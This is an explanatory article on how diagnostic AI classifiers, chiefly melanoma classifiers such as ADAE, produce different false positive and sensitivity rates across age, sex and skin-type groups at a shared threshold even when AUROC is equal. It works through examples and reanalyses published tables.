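# Reporting the errors of diagnostic AI by age, sex, race and skin type at a fixed decision threshold

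## How a score becomes a diagnosis, and what AUROC leaves out

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that takes data about a patient, such as a photograph of a mole or a chest X-ray, and returns a score. A higher score means the data more closely resemble those of patients with the disease. Developers have built classifiers to look for melanoma, breast cancer, eye damage from diabetes and signs of disease on chest X-rays, among other things.

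To turn a classifier's score into a diagnosis, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which a patient is called positive. Usually the same threshold is used for every patient. A classifier can then separate sick from healthy patients equally well among women and men, or among the young and the old, and still raise more false alarms or miss more disease in one group. Detecting these differences requires stratified reporting, which means giving results for each patient group as well as overall, and a measure calculated at the chosen threshold. The most familiar summary of a classifier's quality, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), does not depend on the threshold.

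### The two-by-two table

When a yes-or-no call is compared with the true diagnosis, there are four possible outcomes. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports the number of each for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The data cover 894 women, and the threshold is a 10% probability of malignancy.

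| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (10% or more) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
| Negative (below 10%) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier calls positive, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it calls negative, 296 of 460, or 64%. The false positive rate (FPR) is one minus specificity, so 36%. The pair of sensitivity and specificity that a threshold produces in a given population is the operating point. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, because more patients of both kinds now reach it. (A false positive is a different thing from an overdiagnosis, which is the diagnosis of a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient.)

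Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one column of the table, but a doctor with a new patient does not know which column the patient belongs in. The positive predictive value (PPV) is calculated from the top row, as the share of women with a positive call who had cancer. Here it was 414 of 578, or 72%. PPV depends on how common the disease is. Nearly half the women in this dataset had a malignant tumour; if only one in ten had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 23%. Two patient groups can therefore have identical error rates but quite different PPVs.

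Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates of disease. If a model gives each of a hundred patients a 10% probability of having the disease, about ten of them should have it. In the validation data, Van Calster and colleagues counted 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX's predicted probabilities added up to.

### How developers set a threshold and freeze it

One way to choose a threshold is to weigh the harms of the errors it would produce. Operating extensively on every woman whose probability of cancer is 10% or more means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% acceptable for ADNEX, so the choice is a medical judgement on which reasonable people differ.

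Many imaging studies instead choose a threshold to meet a target sensitivity. The developers split their patients into training, validation and test sets. They fit the classifier on the training set, run it on the validation set, and look only at the scores of the validation patients who have the disease. For a target of 95%, the threshold is the score that 95% of these patients reach or exceed. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) used a target of 80%, so its threshold was the 20th percentile of the diseased patients' scores. The developers then apply the threshold unchanged to the test set.

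This procedure uses only diseased patients to set the threshold, so it does not control specificity. It meets the sensitivity target for the diseased validation patients as a whole, but not necessarily for each group. If nine in ten of those patients belong to one group, that group largely determines the threshold for everybody.

Freezing the threshold before testing avoids overstating its accuracy, because a threshold chosen for its performance on one sample will look better on that sample than elsewhere. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024) measured this effect by drawing simulated studies from a large database. Choosing the best cutoff and testing it on the same 100 people overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points on average. With 1,000 people, the overstatement was still 1.8 points.

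How closely a fixed threshold meets its target depends on how closely new patients resemble those used to set it. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis*, preset a threshold for 95% sensitivity for a melanoma classifier called ADAE and observed 96.8% sensitivity and 37.4% specificity. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024) preset a threshold for 85% sensitivity for the same classifier and observed 92%. Both differences were fairly small and meant fewer missed melanomas than planned. *ORDER-DR* (2026) tested a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. A threshold intended to give 95% sensitivity gave 94% on test images from the same source but 43% on a second public dataset.

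Van Calster and colleagues object on principle to target sensitivities. The same 90% sensitivity can correspond to very different trade-offs between missed cancers and needless interventions, depending on specificity and how common the disease is, though they grant that "We need to find at least 90% of cancers" sounds reasonable. Their objection seems right, but a target sensitivity only requires scores that rank patients sensibly, while the alternative requires well-calibrated probabilities, which many image classifiers do not produce.

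### AUROC as a count of pairs

AUROC measures how well the scores rank patients with the disease above patients without it. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 1 means the patient with the disease always scores higher, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

For example, if two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patient at 0.9 outscores all three healthy patients, and the one at 0.4 outscores two. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.83.

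This calculation used no threshold, but AUROC can also be calculated from thresholds. McDermott, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that AUROC equals one minus the average false positive rate (FPR) when a threshold is set at each diseased patient's score. In the small case, a threshold of 0.9 flags no healthy patient and a threshold of 0.4 flags one of three, so the average FPR is one sixth and AUROC is again 0.83. AUROC is also the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against FPR for every possible threshold. A clinic works at one operating point on this curve, but the area summarises the whole curve and belongs to no specific point, as Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024) explain in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*.

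AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. AUROC would stay the same, but the model would advise even a woman at extremely high risk against extensive surgery. Even within a single patient group, AUROC does not show whether a model systematically over- or underestimates risk. For this reason, *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) adds calibration to its comparison of melanoma classifiers.

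### Two groups with equal AUROC and one threshold

An invented example shows how much AUROC can hide. In group A, healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0, and diseased patients' scores follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Group B is the same except that every score is 0.5 higher, so the means are 0.5 and 2.5. A different camera could cause this shift, as could a feature of older skin that the program treats as a faint sign of disease.

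For normal distributions AUROC has a simple formula, which Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki give:

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean scores of diseased and healthy patients, σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The means are 2 apart in both groups, so AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41) = 0.92. By this measure, the classifier performs equally well in both groups.

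Now suppose the developers set the threshold for 95% sensitivity in group A, perhaps because nearly all their validation patients came from it. Five per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean, so with a diseased mean of 2, the threshold is 2 − 1.645 = 0.355. In group A, 64% of healthy patients score below that and get a negative call. In group B, the same threshold is 2.145 below the diseased mean, so 98% of diseased patients reach it. But it is also 0.145 below the healthy mean, so only 44% of healthy patients get a negative call.

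The table gives the consequences for 1,000 patients in each group, of whom 100 have the disease.

| Shared threshold 0.355 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 98% |
| Specificity | 64% | 44% |
| FPR | 36% | 56% |
| Diseased patients missed | 5 | 2 |
| False positives | 325 | 502 |
| PPV | 23% | 16% |

Group B has three fewer missed patients and 177 more false alarms. Whether its members are worse off depends on what follows a positive call, since a second look at a photograph is much less serious than a biopsy. If group B's scores had been 0.5 lower instead of higher, its sensitivity would have been 87% and its specificity 80%, and the group's problem would have been missed disease rather than false alarms.

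This also happens in practice. Lotfinia and colleagues found gaps in FPR without significant gaps in AUROC in many chest X-ray models. The remedy looks easy in the invented case, because a separate threshold of 0.855 would bring group B to exactly 95% and 64%.

A gap in false positive rates at a shared threshold does not by itself establish that the scores are wrong, because scores can be calibrated in both groups and still produce a gap. If the disease is equally common in both groups, at 10%, a patient who scores exactly 0.355 has a 3.0% chance of disease in group A and a 1.1% chance in group B. Any single formula that turns scores into probabilities must then be wrong for at least one group. If the prevalence is instead 23% in group B and stays at 10% in group A, group B's higher scores match its higher risk, and a given score means the same probability of disease in either group. The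 scores can then be perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the false positive rates are still 36% and 56%, because those rates do not depend on how common the disease is. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) cites earlier proofs that calibration and equal error rates are in general impossible to have together.

### What a pooled AUROC mixes together

Many studies report a single AUROC for all patients. Kallus and Zhou show that this figure is a weighted average over every combination of groups from which a pair can come. With two groups there are four:

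| Diseased patient from | Healthy patient from | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.92 |
| B | B | 0.92 |
| A | B | 0.86 |
| B | A | 0.96 |

The shift affects the mixed pairs. A diseased patient from group A is more often ranked below healthy patients from the other group, because their scores are inflated. If the groups contribute equal numbers of diseased patients and equal numbers of healthy patients, the pooled AUROC is 0.915, which is so close to 0.92 that the shift would be easy to miss.

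The same classifier's pooled AUROC changes when the proportions change. If 90% of the diseased patients come from group B and 90% of the healthy ones from group A, it rises to 0.95, which is higher than the AUROC within either group. If those proportions are reversed, it drops to 0.87.

Kallus and Zhou propose a separate measure, the cross-group AUC, for pairs of patients from different groups. In data from the Framingham heart study, their model of ten-year coronary risk had the same AUROC, 0.768, for men and for women. But the model ranked a man with the disease above a woman without it 79.5% of the time, and a woman with the disease above a man without it 73.7% of the time. Because the number of cross-group comparisons grows with the number of groups, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, suggest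 one figure per group, computed from every pair with at least one member in that group. They tested it on PREVENT, an equation for cardiovascular risk, with 166,088 patients. The ordinary AUROCs for Black, White and Asian patients were 0.772, 0.773 and 0.785. On the new measure, the Black and White groups each scored 0.79 and the Asian group scored 0.71.

These measures can reveal a shift that within-group AUROCs miss, but they are still averages over all thresholds. Working out how many healthy women a clinic will recall for further tests requires the FPR among women at the clinic's threshold.

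### Equal area, different shape

A shift in scores is the easier case because both groups have the same ROC curve, and a fixed threshold only places them at different points on it. Groups can also have different ROC curves with the same area under them, and changing the threshold can't make those curves match.

In a third invented group, C, healthy patients score like those of group A, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Diseased patients have a higher mean, 3.16, but their standard deviation is 2, perhaps because they include both very advanced and very early disease. The formula gives Φ(3.16/√5) = Φ(1.41), so AUROC is again 0.92.

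At the shared threshold of 0.355, specificity is 64% in both group A and group C, but sensitivity is 95% in group A and 92% in group C. Raising group C's sensitivity to 95% requires lowering its threshold to −0.13, where its specificity is only 45%, so no threshold gives group C both the sensitivity and the specificity of group A. When both groups have a specificity of 95%, however, the classifier finds 78% of the disease in group C and 64% in group A. The two ROC curves therefore cross, and Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki warn that comparing the areas under crossing curves can lead to the wrong conclusion.

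Changing the threshold moves a group along its own ROC curve. Moving group C onto a better curve would require sharper images, additional clinical information, a retrained model or a similar change. Equal AUROCs therefore don't prove that adjusting thresholds would even out the errors between groups, and a study that makes this claim should show each group's curve.

### Skin type as a group label

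Reporting errors by group requires knowing which group each patient belongs to. Age and sex are usually in the medical record. For skin colour, dermatologists mostly use Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale of how skin burns and tans. The scale defines type I as skin that always burns and never tans, and type VI as skin that never burns.

Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist at Harvard, devised the skin-type scale in 1975 to choose doses of ultraviolet light for psoriasis patients with white skin, as Goon, Banfield and colleagues (2021) recount in *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI*. They call its descriptions of types V and VI wholly inaccurate, since people with dark skin do get sunburn. Those two types were added later and, according to *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* (2018), are based on pigmentation or ethnic origin rather than on the response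 to sunlight, which defines types I to IV.

The Fitzpatrick scale is a poor measure of skin colour. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three scales with readings from a colorimeter, which measures skin colour directly. Fitzpatrick types matched the readings worst by the paper's main index, and the ten-shade Monk scale did somewhat better. The Monk scale also showed larger differences between groups in the scores that ADAE gave to benign lesions. Switching scales would not solve the problem, because raters disagree on both. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025), three raters judged facial photographs of 90 hospital patients. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.29 to 0.63 on the Fitzpatrick scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the range was nearly the same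 on the Monk scale. Labels this inconsistent put some patients in the wrong group, which will tend to make the groups' error rates look more alike than they are.

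## Melanoma classifiers at 95% sensitivity, by age and sex

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs competitions for programs that recognise skin cancer in photographs. More than 3,300 teams entered its 2020 contest, which ADAE won. Dominique and colleagues ran the top three models and a simple baseline on two sets of photographs and counted the false positives by age and sex. On one set, ADAE ranks lesions about equally well in patients under 65 and in older patients, but at the shared threshold it flags 46% of benign lesions in the younger group and 76% in the older group.

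### The models and the photographs

ADAE averages the outputs of 18 neural networks. Fourteen receive only the photograph, and the other four also receive the patient's age and sex, the lesion's location on the body and a few other facts (Ha, Liu and Liu, 2020, *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble*). The runner-up combines 15 networks and uses only photographs, while the third-place model combines eight and also uses patient data. For the baseline, Dominique and colleagues trained one small network on ISIC photographs, without the competitors' refinements.

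The ISIC 2020 test set has 10,982 dermoscopic photographs, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows structures below the skin's surface. They come from six centres in Europe, Australia and the United States, and 261 show melanomas. Most of the benign lesions were probably easy to classify. *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 94% of the images in the matching training set show benign lesions that nobody biopsied. Doctors had typically watched these lesions for six months or more without seeing a malignant change.

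The second set, PROVE-AI, is much harder. Marchetti and colleagues collected it in New York and New Jersey clinics in 2021 and 2022, from 435 patients with 603 lesions, 95 of them melanomas. A dermatologist had already decided to biopsy every lesion, so even the benign ones had looked suspicious.

ADAE's AUROC is 0.949 on ISIC 2020 and 0.850 on PROVE-AI. Dominique and colleagues suggest several reasons for such drops, including differences between the datasets and poor generalisation to new data. Marchetti and colleagues had found that ADAE's AUROC was 0.854 when they kept only the ISIC 2020 test images with a diagnosis confirmed under the microscope. This points to a simpler reason, since removing the easy benign lesions accounts for nearly all of ADAE's drop without any change of hospital.

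### Thresholds fitted to the test data

Dominique and colleagues report every model at a "95% threshold" but do not explain how they set it. They almost certainly used the test patients' diagnoses to choose a new threshold for each model on each dataset, rather than carrying one over from ISIC 2020 to PROVE-AI. All four models found 91 of the 95 melanomas on PROVE-AI, and the printed percentages for each model on ISIC 2020 fit 248 of 261. Those are the smallest whole numbers that reach 95%, and four different models would be very unlikely to produce the same counts with thresholds set on other data.

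Choosing each model's threshold from the test results is a reasonable way to compare models, since it puts them all at the same sensitivity. It is less useful for predicting how a model would perform in a clinic with a threshold fixed in advance. It also makes the results depend on a few unusual cases. If a model misses four of 95 melanomas, its threshold is the fifth-lowest melanoma score. A slightly different sample could have changed that score, and therefore the specificity for every group.

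Within each dataset a model still has one threshold for everybody, so the gaps between groups are gaps at a shared threshold.

### ISIC 2020: the same AUROC and 688 more false positives

The table gives each model's false positives on ISIC 2020. The specificity in brackets is recalculated from the counts.

| ISIC 2020 | Benign lesions | ADAE | Runner-up | Third place | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
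| All | 10,721 | 3,157 (71%) | 2,469 (77%) | 2,294 (79%) | 5,864 (45%) |
| Under 50 | 5,239 | 1,601 (69%) | 1,113 (79%) | unclear | 3,002 (43%) |
| 50 and over | 5,482 | 1,556 (72%) | 1,356 (75%) | unclear | 2,862 (48%) |
| Women | 4,637 | 1,307 (72%) | 1,018 (78%) | 867 (81%) | 2,452 (47%) |
| Men | 6,084 | 1,850 (70%) | 1,451 (76%) | 1,427 (77%) | 3,412 (44%) |

ADAE and the runner-up both have an AUROC of 0.949, but at 95% sensitivity ADAE flagged 688 more benign lesions. Because the areas are equal, ADAE's ROC curve must be higher than the runner-up's at some other thresholds, but that does not help a clinic that wants 95% sensitivity. Dominique and colleagues write that ADAE may "over-diagnose", though they counted false positives, not overdiagnosed cancers.

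The age differences are small. ADAE is slightly more specific in the older group, and the runner-up is slightly more specific in the younger one. The most interesting difference by sex is in the third-place model. Its AUROC is 0.952 for women and 0.953 for men, and its specificity is higher for women. But its sensitivity is 91% for women and 97% for men; it missed 8 of 90 melanomas in women and 5 of 171 in men. Slightly lower scores in women would produce this pattern, but the numbers are too small to be sure of it.

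### PROVE-AI: a large gap by age

The top three models rank in reverse order on PROVE-AI. We swapped the counts for women and men in the last three columns, as explained below.

| PROVE-AI | Benign lesions | ADAE | Runner-up | Third place | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 508 | 303 (40%) | 375 (26%) | 457 (10%) | 445 (12%) |
| Under 65 | 275 | 127 (54%) | 177 (36%) | 248 (10%) | 233 (15%) |
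| 65 and over | 233 | 176 (24%) | 198 (15%) | 209 (10%) | 212 (9%) |
| Women | 292 | 163 (44%) | 205 (30%) | 256 (12%) | 266 (9%) |
| Men | 216 | 140 (35%) | 170 (21%) | 201 (7%) | 179 (17%) |

ADAE had the most false positives of the top three models on ISIC 2020 but has the fewest here. The third-place model's AUROC fell from the highest of the four, 0.953, to the lowest, 0.704, and it now produces more false positives than the baseline. Choosing the model with the fewest false positives on ISIC 2020 would therefore have meant choosing the worst one for these clinics. Dominique and colleagues attribute the third-place model's decline to overfitting, meaning that it had learned peculiarities of the ISIC photographs.

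ADAE's AUROC is similar for patients under 65 (0.853) and those 65 and older (0.833), but its specificity is 54% in the younger group and 24% in the older one. This gap of 29 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval is about 21 to 37 points if each lesion is treated as independent, and should be somewhat wider because some patients contributed several lesions. The runner-up has a gap of 21 points. The third-place model has no gap because it flags nine in ten benign lesions at any age, so its equal error rates have no practical value.

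The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) considers the case where a positive call leads automatically to a biopsy. Many people, especially older people, would then have needless biopsies. In PROVE-AI, the dermatologists already planned to biopsy every lesion, so ADAE could only have reduced the number of biopsies. Following its negative calls would have avoided biopsies of 148 benign lesions in the younger group and 57 in the older group, but missed two melanomas in each, so older patients would have had much less benefit for a similar risk.

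ADAE's AUROC is lower for women than for men (0.804 versus 0.865), but its specificity at the threshold is higher for women (44% versus 35%). It missed two melanomas in each sex. Reporting only AUROC by sex would have suggested that ADAE serves women worse and led readers to expect more false alarms among them.

### Errors in the published table

Dominique and colleagues report the number of lesions, melanomas and false positives in each row, so a reader can recalculate every specificity. Most of the recalculated values match the printed percentages, but several do not.

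The most obvious error is in the PROVE-AI sex rows. The published table lists 256 false positives in men for the third-place model and 266 for the baseline. Men had 279 lesions, of which 63 were melanomas, so only 216 could have been false positives. The runner-up's counts are possible, but they imply a specificity of 5% in men, while the table lists 21%. Swapping the female and male counts for these three models makes all six specificities match the printed percentages. ADAE's counts already match. The counts for the other three models are probably transposed and the percentages correct.

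On ISIC 2020 the trouble is in the age rows:

- ADAE's printed specificity is 69% in both age groups and 71% overall, which is impossible, since the overall figure is a weighted average of the two. The counts give 69% and 72%. Its sensitivity is likewise 94% in both groups and 95% overall, so the older group's percentages may simply repeat the younger group's.
- The third-place model's false positives by age, 1,427 and 867, are exactly its counts for men and women. Its percentages by age are wrong as well, because sensitivities of 95% and 90% cannot average 95%. Nothing else in the table lets a reader restore these rows, which is why they are marked "unclear" above.

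In a smaller error, the text gives 51.6% as the share of ISIC 2020 participants under 50 and 49.1% as the share of PROVE-AI participants under 65, but by the table's counts these are the shares of the older groups.

These errors don't affect ADAE's age gap on PROVE-AI, where counts and percentages agree, but they are a good reason to print numerators and denominators. If the table had given only percentages, readers might have taken the specificity of 69% in both age groups as evidence that ADAE performs equally well in both. They also could not have noticed that 256 false positives was too many without knowing the number of benign lesions. Counts matter even more for ISIC 2020, because the organisers withheld the diagnoses of the test images when they published the dataset, so that they could reuse the images in later contests.

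Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) found such errors in two of the 11 studies they reviewed in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, and had to recalculate the results. In one study, the sample sizes of the groups appeared to be swapped, and in the other, the specificity did not match the two-by-two table. They could correct the results only because the studies had published raw counts.

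### The same classifier at preset thresholds

Fitting the threshold to the test data could in principle have exaggerated the age gap, but two other studies avoided this by fixing ADAE's threshold beforehand. Marchetti and colleagues used the score that gave 95% sensitivity on the ISIC 2020 test set. At that threshold, ADAE found 92 of the 95 melanomas among the PROVE-AI lesions and raised 318 false alarms. In the later analysis, which fitted the threshold afterwards, it found 91 and raised 303, so the fitting made ADAE look only slightly better.

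The German study, *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, collected suspicious lesions at eight university hospitals between 2021 and 2023. Its researchers used one hospital's lesions to choose a threshold that would give at least 85% sensitivity, then applied it to 1,571 lesions from the other seven. They took six photographs of each lesion and combined the classifier's scores for them.

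| ADAE | Lesions | Melanomas | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PROVE-AI, fitted threshold** | | | | | |
| Under 65 | 307 | 32 | 0.853 | 94% | 54% |
| 65 and over | 296 | 63 | 0.833 | 97% | 24% |
| **PROVE-AI, preset threshold** | | | | | |
| Under 65 | 349 | 36 | 0.867 | 97% | 46% |
| 65 and over | 254 | 59 | 0.829 | 97% | 24% |
| **German hospitals, preset threshold** | | | | | |
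| Under 35 | 177 | 14 | 0.974 | 100% | 77.9% |
| 35 to 54 | 372 | 109 | 0.931 | 94.5% | 69.2% |
| 55 to 74 | 571 | 287 | 0.913 | 91.3% | 67.3% |
| Over 74 | 451 | 243 | 0.879 | 91.8% | 56.7% |

Specificity falls with age in all three analyses. The two PROVE-AI papers split the same 603 lesions identically by sex, but the later paper puts 42 more in the older age group. This may be due to rounding, because if the public PROVE-AI records round ages to the nearest five years, patients aged 63 and 64 would count as 65. Rotemberg and colleagues describe the ages in the ISIC 2020 records as approximate.

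In the German data, AUROC also falls with age, and the difference between the youngest and oldest groups is statistically significant. ADAE is therefore worse there at ranking melanomas above other lesions in older patients, and a separate threshold for each age group could not remove the whole difference in error rates.

The German researchers nevertheless concluded that ADAE generalises robustly across ages, because a Breslow–Day test found no significant association between age and its performance (p = 0.104). That test compares odds ratios, and it is poorly suited to detecting differences in false positive rates. The odds ratio here is the odds of a positive call in melanomas divided by the odds in benign lesions. A sensitivity of 90% with a specificity of 80% gives (0.90/0.10) × (0.80/0.20) = 36. A sensitivity of 96% with a specificity of 60% gives (0.96/0.04) × (0.60/0.40), which is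 also 36. Two groups with these results would have the same odds ratio, so the test could not detect that one had twice the false positive rate of the other.

Specificity was again higher for women than for men, at 70.5% versus 64.6% in Germany and 41% versus 32% in Marchetti and colleagues' analysis. Marchetti and colleagues found that the sex difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for age (p = 0.26), but the age difference remained significant after they adjusted for sex (p = 0.004).

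### Why older patients get more false alarms

Much of the age gap probably comes from the kinds of lesions older patients have. At the preset threshold on PROVE-AI, ADAE flagged 45% of ordinary moles, but 74% of seborrheic keratoses (harmless warty growths), 87% of lentigines (flat brown spots) and 92% of actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by the sun). These last three types become more common with age and sun exposure. Specificity was 60% where the surrounding skin had no visible sun damage and 33% where it had. Marchetti and colleagues' adjustment for sex does not separate the effect of age from that of lesion type, so their analysis cannot show how much of the gap would remain if younger and older patients were compared on the same type of lesion, such as moles.

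Some of the false positives were other skin cancers, which most doctors would want to biopsy anyway. ADAE flagged all 22 basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas in PROVE-AI, and these count as false positives because ADAE is meant to detect only melanoma.

Specificity also depends on which lesions doctors choose to test. ADAE's specificity ranged from 0% to 45% across the five dermatologists who contributed most of the PROVE-AI lesions, a wider range than across the age groups.

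In the German study, the dermatologists' own specificity also fell with age, from 96% in patients under 35 to 70% in those over 74, a somewhat steeper drop than ADAE's. This makes it less likely that the age gap is specific to one program.

Developers may do little to narrow the age gap by adding more photographs of older patients to the training data, at least with fairly standard networks. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to separate malignant from benign lesions, using training sets with different mixtures of ages. The classifiers did worst in the older groups whatever the mixture. Sex gaps, by contrast, arose mainly from imbalances in the training data.

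Older patients' suspicious lesions are also more often melanomas. In PROVE-AI the share was 10% under 65 and 21% at 65 and over, and in Germany it rose from 8% in the youngest group to 54% in the oldest. A positive call is therefore more often correct in an older patient, despite the lower specificity. The PPV in PROVE-AI was 19% in the younger group and 26% in the older one, and in Germany it was about 28% under 35 and 71% over 74. A larger share of older patients with benign lesions still get a false alarm, which a comparison of ADAE's PPV alone would miss.

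Higher scores in older patients would be justified if they matched this higher risk, as in the invented example with a prevalence of 23%. Calibration measures whether they do.

### A search for miscalibrated groups

Researchers usually check calibration by group by choosing some groups and comparing predicted with observed rates in each. This can miss a problem confined to a group they didn't choose, such as older women with lesions on the legs. Dominique and colleagues used a test that searches for such groups. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues devised the test in *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) for datasets too small to examine every combination of characteristics.

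The test begins by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. From age, sex, body site, hospital and the original prediction, this error model estimates how far the true risk lies above or below the predicted probability. The auditor then takes lesions that the error model has not been trained on, lines them up from the largest predicted error to the smallest, and keeps a running total. In the search for underestimated risk, each lesion adds

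(y − p − δ) × g

where y is 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a benign lesion, p is the classifier's probability, g is the predicted error and δ is a tolerance, the size of error that the auditor is prepared to ignore.

For example, ADAE might give each of ten lesions a 20% probability of melanoma while the error model predicts that the true risk is 30 percentage points higher. With a tolerance of zero, each melanoma adds 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the total and each benign lesion subtracts 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The total doesn't change if two of the ten are melanomas, as ADAE predicts, but it rises by 0.90 if five are. A steep rise in the line therefore marks a group whose risk the classifier underestimates, and the line levels off or falls when it reaches lesions with sound predictions. The test statistic is the line's highest point. To find out how high the line could peak by chance, the auditor simulates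 diagnoses from the classifier's own probabilities many times and records the peak each time. The auditor uses a mirror-image version of the test to look for overestimated risk.

Dominique and colleagues applied both versions to ADAE and to two of its networks, one that receives patient data and one that does not, on both datasets. In all 12 tests the real peak was higher than every simulated one, so each model over- or underestimated risk in at least one group. They then shuffled one characteristic at a time among the patients to see how far the peak dropped. Age mattered most in 11 of the 12 tests, leaving aside the prediction itself. In the other test, which looked for overestimated risk on ISIC 2020 in the network that receives patient data, photographs from Barcelona mattered most. Dominique and colleagues take this as a hint that giving a network the patient's age helps to control age-related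 overestimation. The evidence is weak, because they tried only one network of each kind and age mattered most in the same network's other three tests.

The 12 rejections give little information about the size of the errors. The tolerance was zero, so with nearly 11,000 photographs even a trivial departure from perfect calibration could produce a rejection.

There is also some doubt about what the test measured in ADAE. On ISIC 2020, the statistic was 127 for overestimated risk and 8 for underestimated risk, and Dominique and colleagues conclude that ADAE is more prone to overestimation there. But Ha and colleagues' winning entry averages each network's ranks, so a score of 0.9 means that an image ranks above about 90% of the others, not that it has a 90% chance of being a melanoma. Ranks average 0.5, and only 2.4% of the ISIC 2020 images are melanomas, so reading ranks as probabilities would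 greatly overestimate risk. Marchetti and colleagues' version averages logarithms instead and gives negative scores, which also need converting. Dominique and colleagues describe no conversion. Their two single networks, which do produce probabilities, had much lower overestimation statistics on the same images, 21 and 17.

The importance of age is better supported, because it also appears in the single networks. But the shuffling shows only that age helps to predict the errors, not which ages have scores that are too high. Age ranked first for ADAE in the searches for both overestimated and underestimated risk. The observed melanoma rates in the two age groups on PROVE-AI are 10% and 21%. Comparing these rates with ADAE's average predicted probability in each group would show whether it exaggerates the risk of older patients, but the paper does not give those averages.

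## Skin type and the problem of small groups

PROVE-AI has more than 250 lesions on each side of its age split, but very few from patients with darker skin. Of the 435 patients, 96% were White, only 18 had type IV skin, and none had type V or VI. Those 18 patients contributed 22 lesions, three of which were melanomas.

ADAE found all three type IV melanomas, so Marchetti and colleagues and Dominique and colleagues both report a sensitivity of 100% for type IV. A classifier that detects only half of all melanomas would also find all three one time in eight. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true sensitivities reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 29% to 100%. The lower end is the cube root of 0.025, the sensitivity at which a classifier would detect three out of three only 2.5% of the time. The specificity estimate is barely more precise. At the preset threshold, ADAE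 classified 9 of the 19 benign type IV lesions as negative, a specificity of 47% with an interval from 24% to 71%.

### Two versions of the PROVE-AI skin types

The original study and the later analysis used the same classifier on the same 603 lesions, with the same number in each skin type, but their results by skin type are very different.

| Skin type | Lesions | Melanomas, original | Sensitivity | Specificity | Melanomas implied by later rates | Sensitivity | Specificity |
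|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 46 | 16 | 88% | 20% | 9 | 100% | 49% |
| II | 333 | 57 | 98% | 32% | 52 | 94% | 39% |
| III | 202 | 19 | 100% | 48% | 31 | 97% | 41% |
| IV | 22 | 3 | 100% | 47% | 3 | 100% | 37% |

Dominique and colleagues print the original melanoma counts of 16, 57, 19 and 3, but their rates for types I to III do not fit those counts. If type I had 16 melanomas, it would have only 30 benign lesions, but the table lists 33 false positives for the third-place model and 35 for the baseline. Counts of 9, 52, 31 and 3 fit all 32 printed sensitivities and specificities. They also total 95 melanomas and give each of the four models 91 detections, as in the overall row.

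Changing the threshold doesn't change which lesions are melanomas, so some melanomas must have moved from one skin type to another. Most likely, someone matched skin types to the wrong lesions when merging the files. If the skin types had been assigned at random among the 603 lesions, the expected melanoma counts would be 7, 52, 32 and 3, which are very close to the counts implied by the later rates. The published table isn't enough to prove this, but the original rows are consistent with their own counts and are safer to use.

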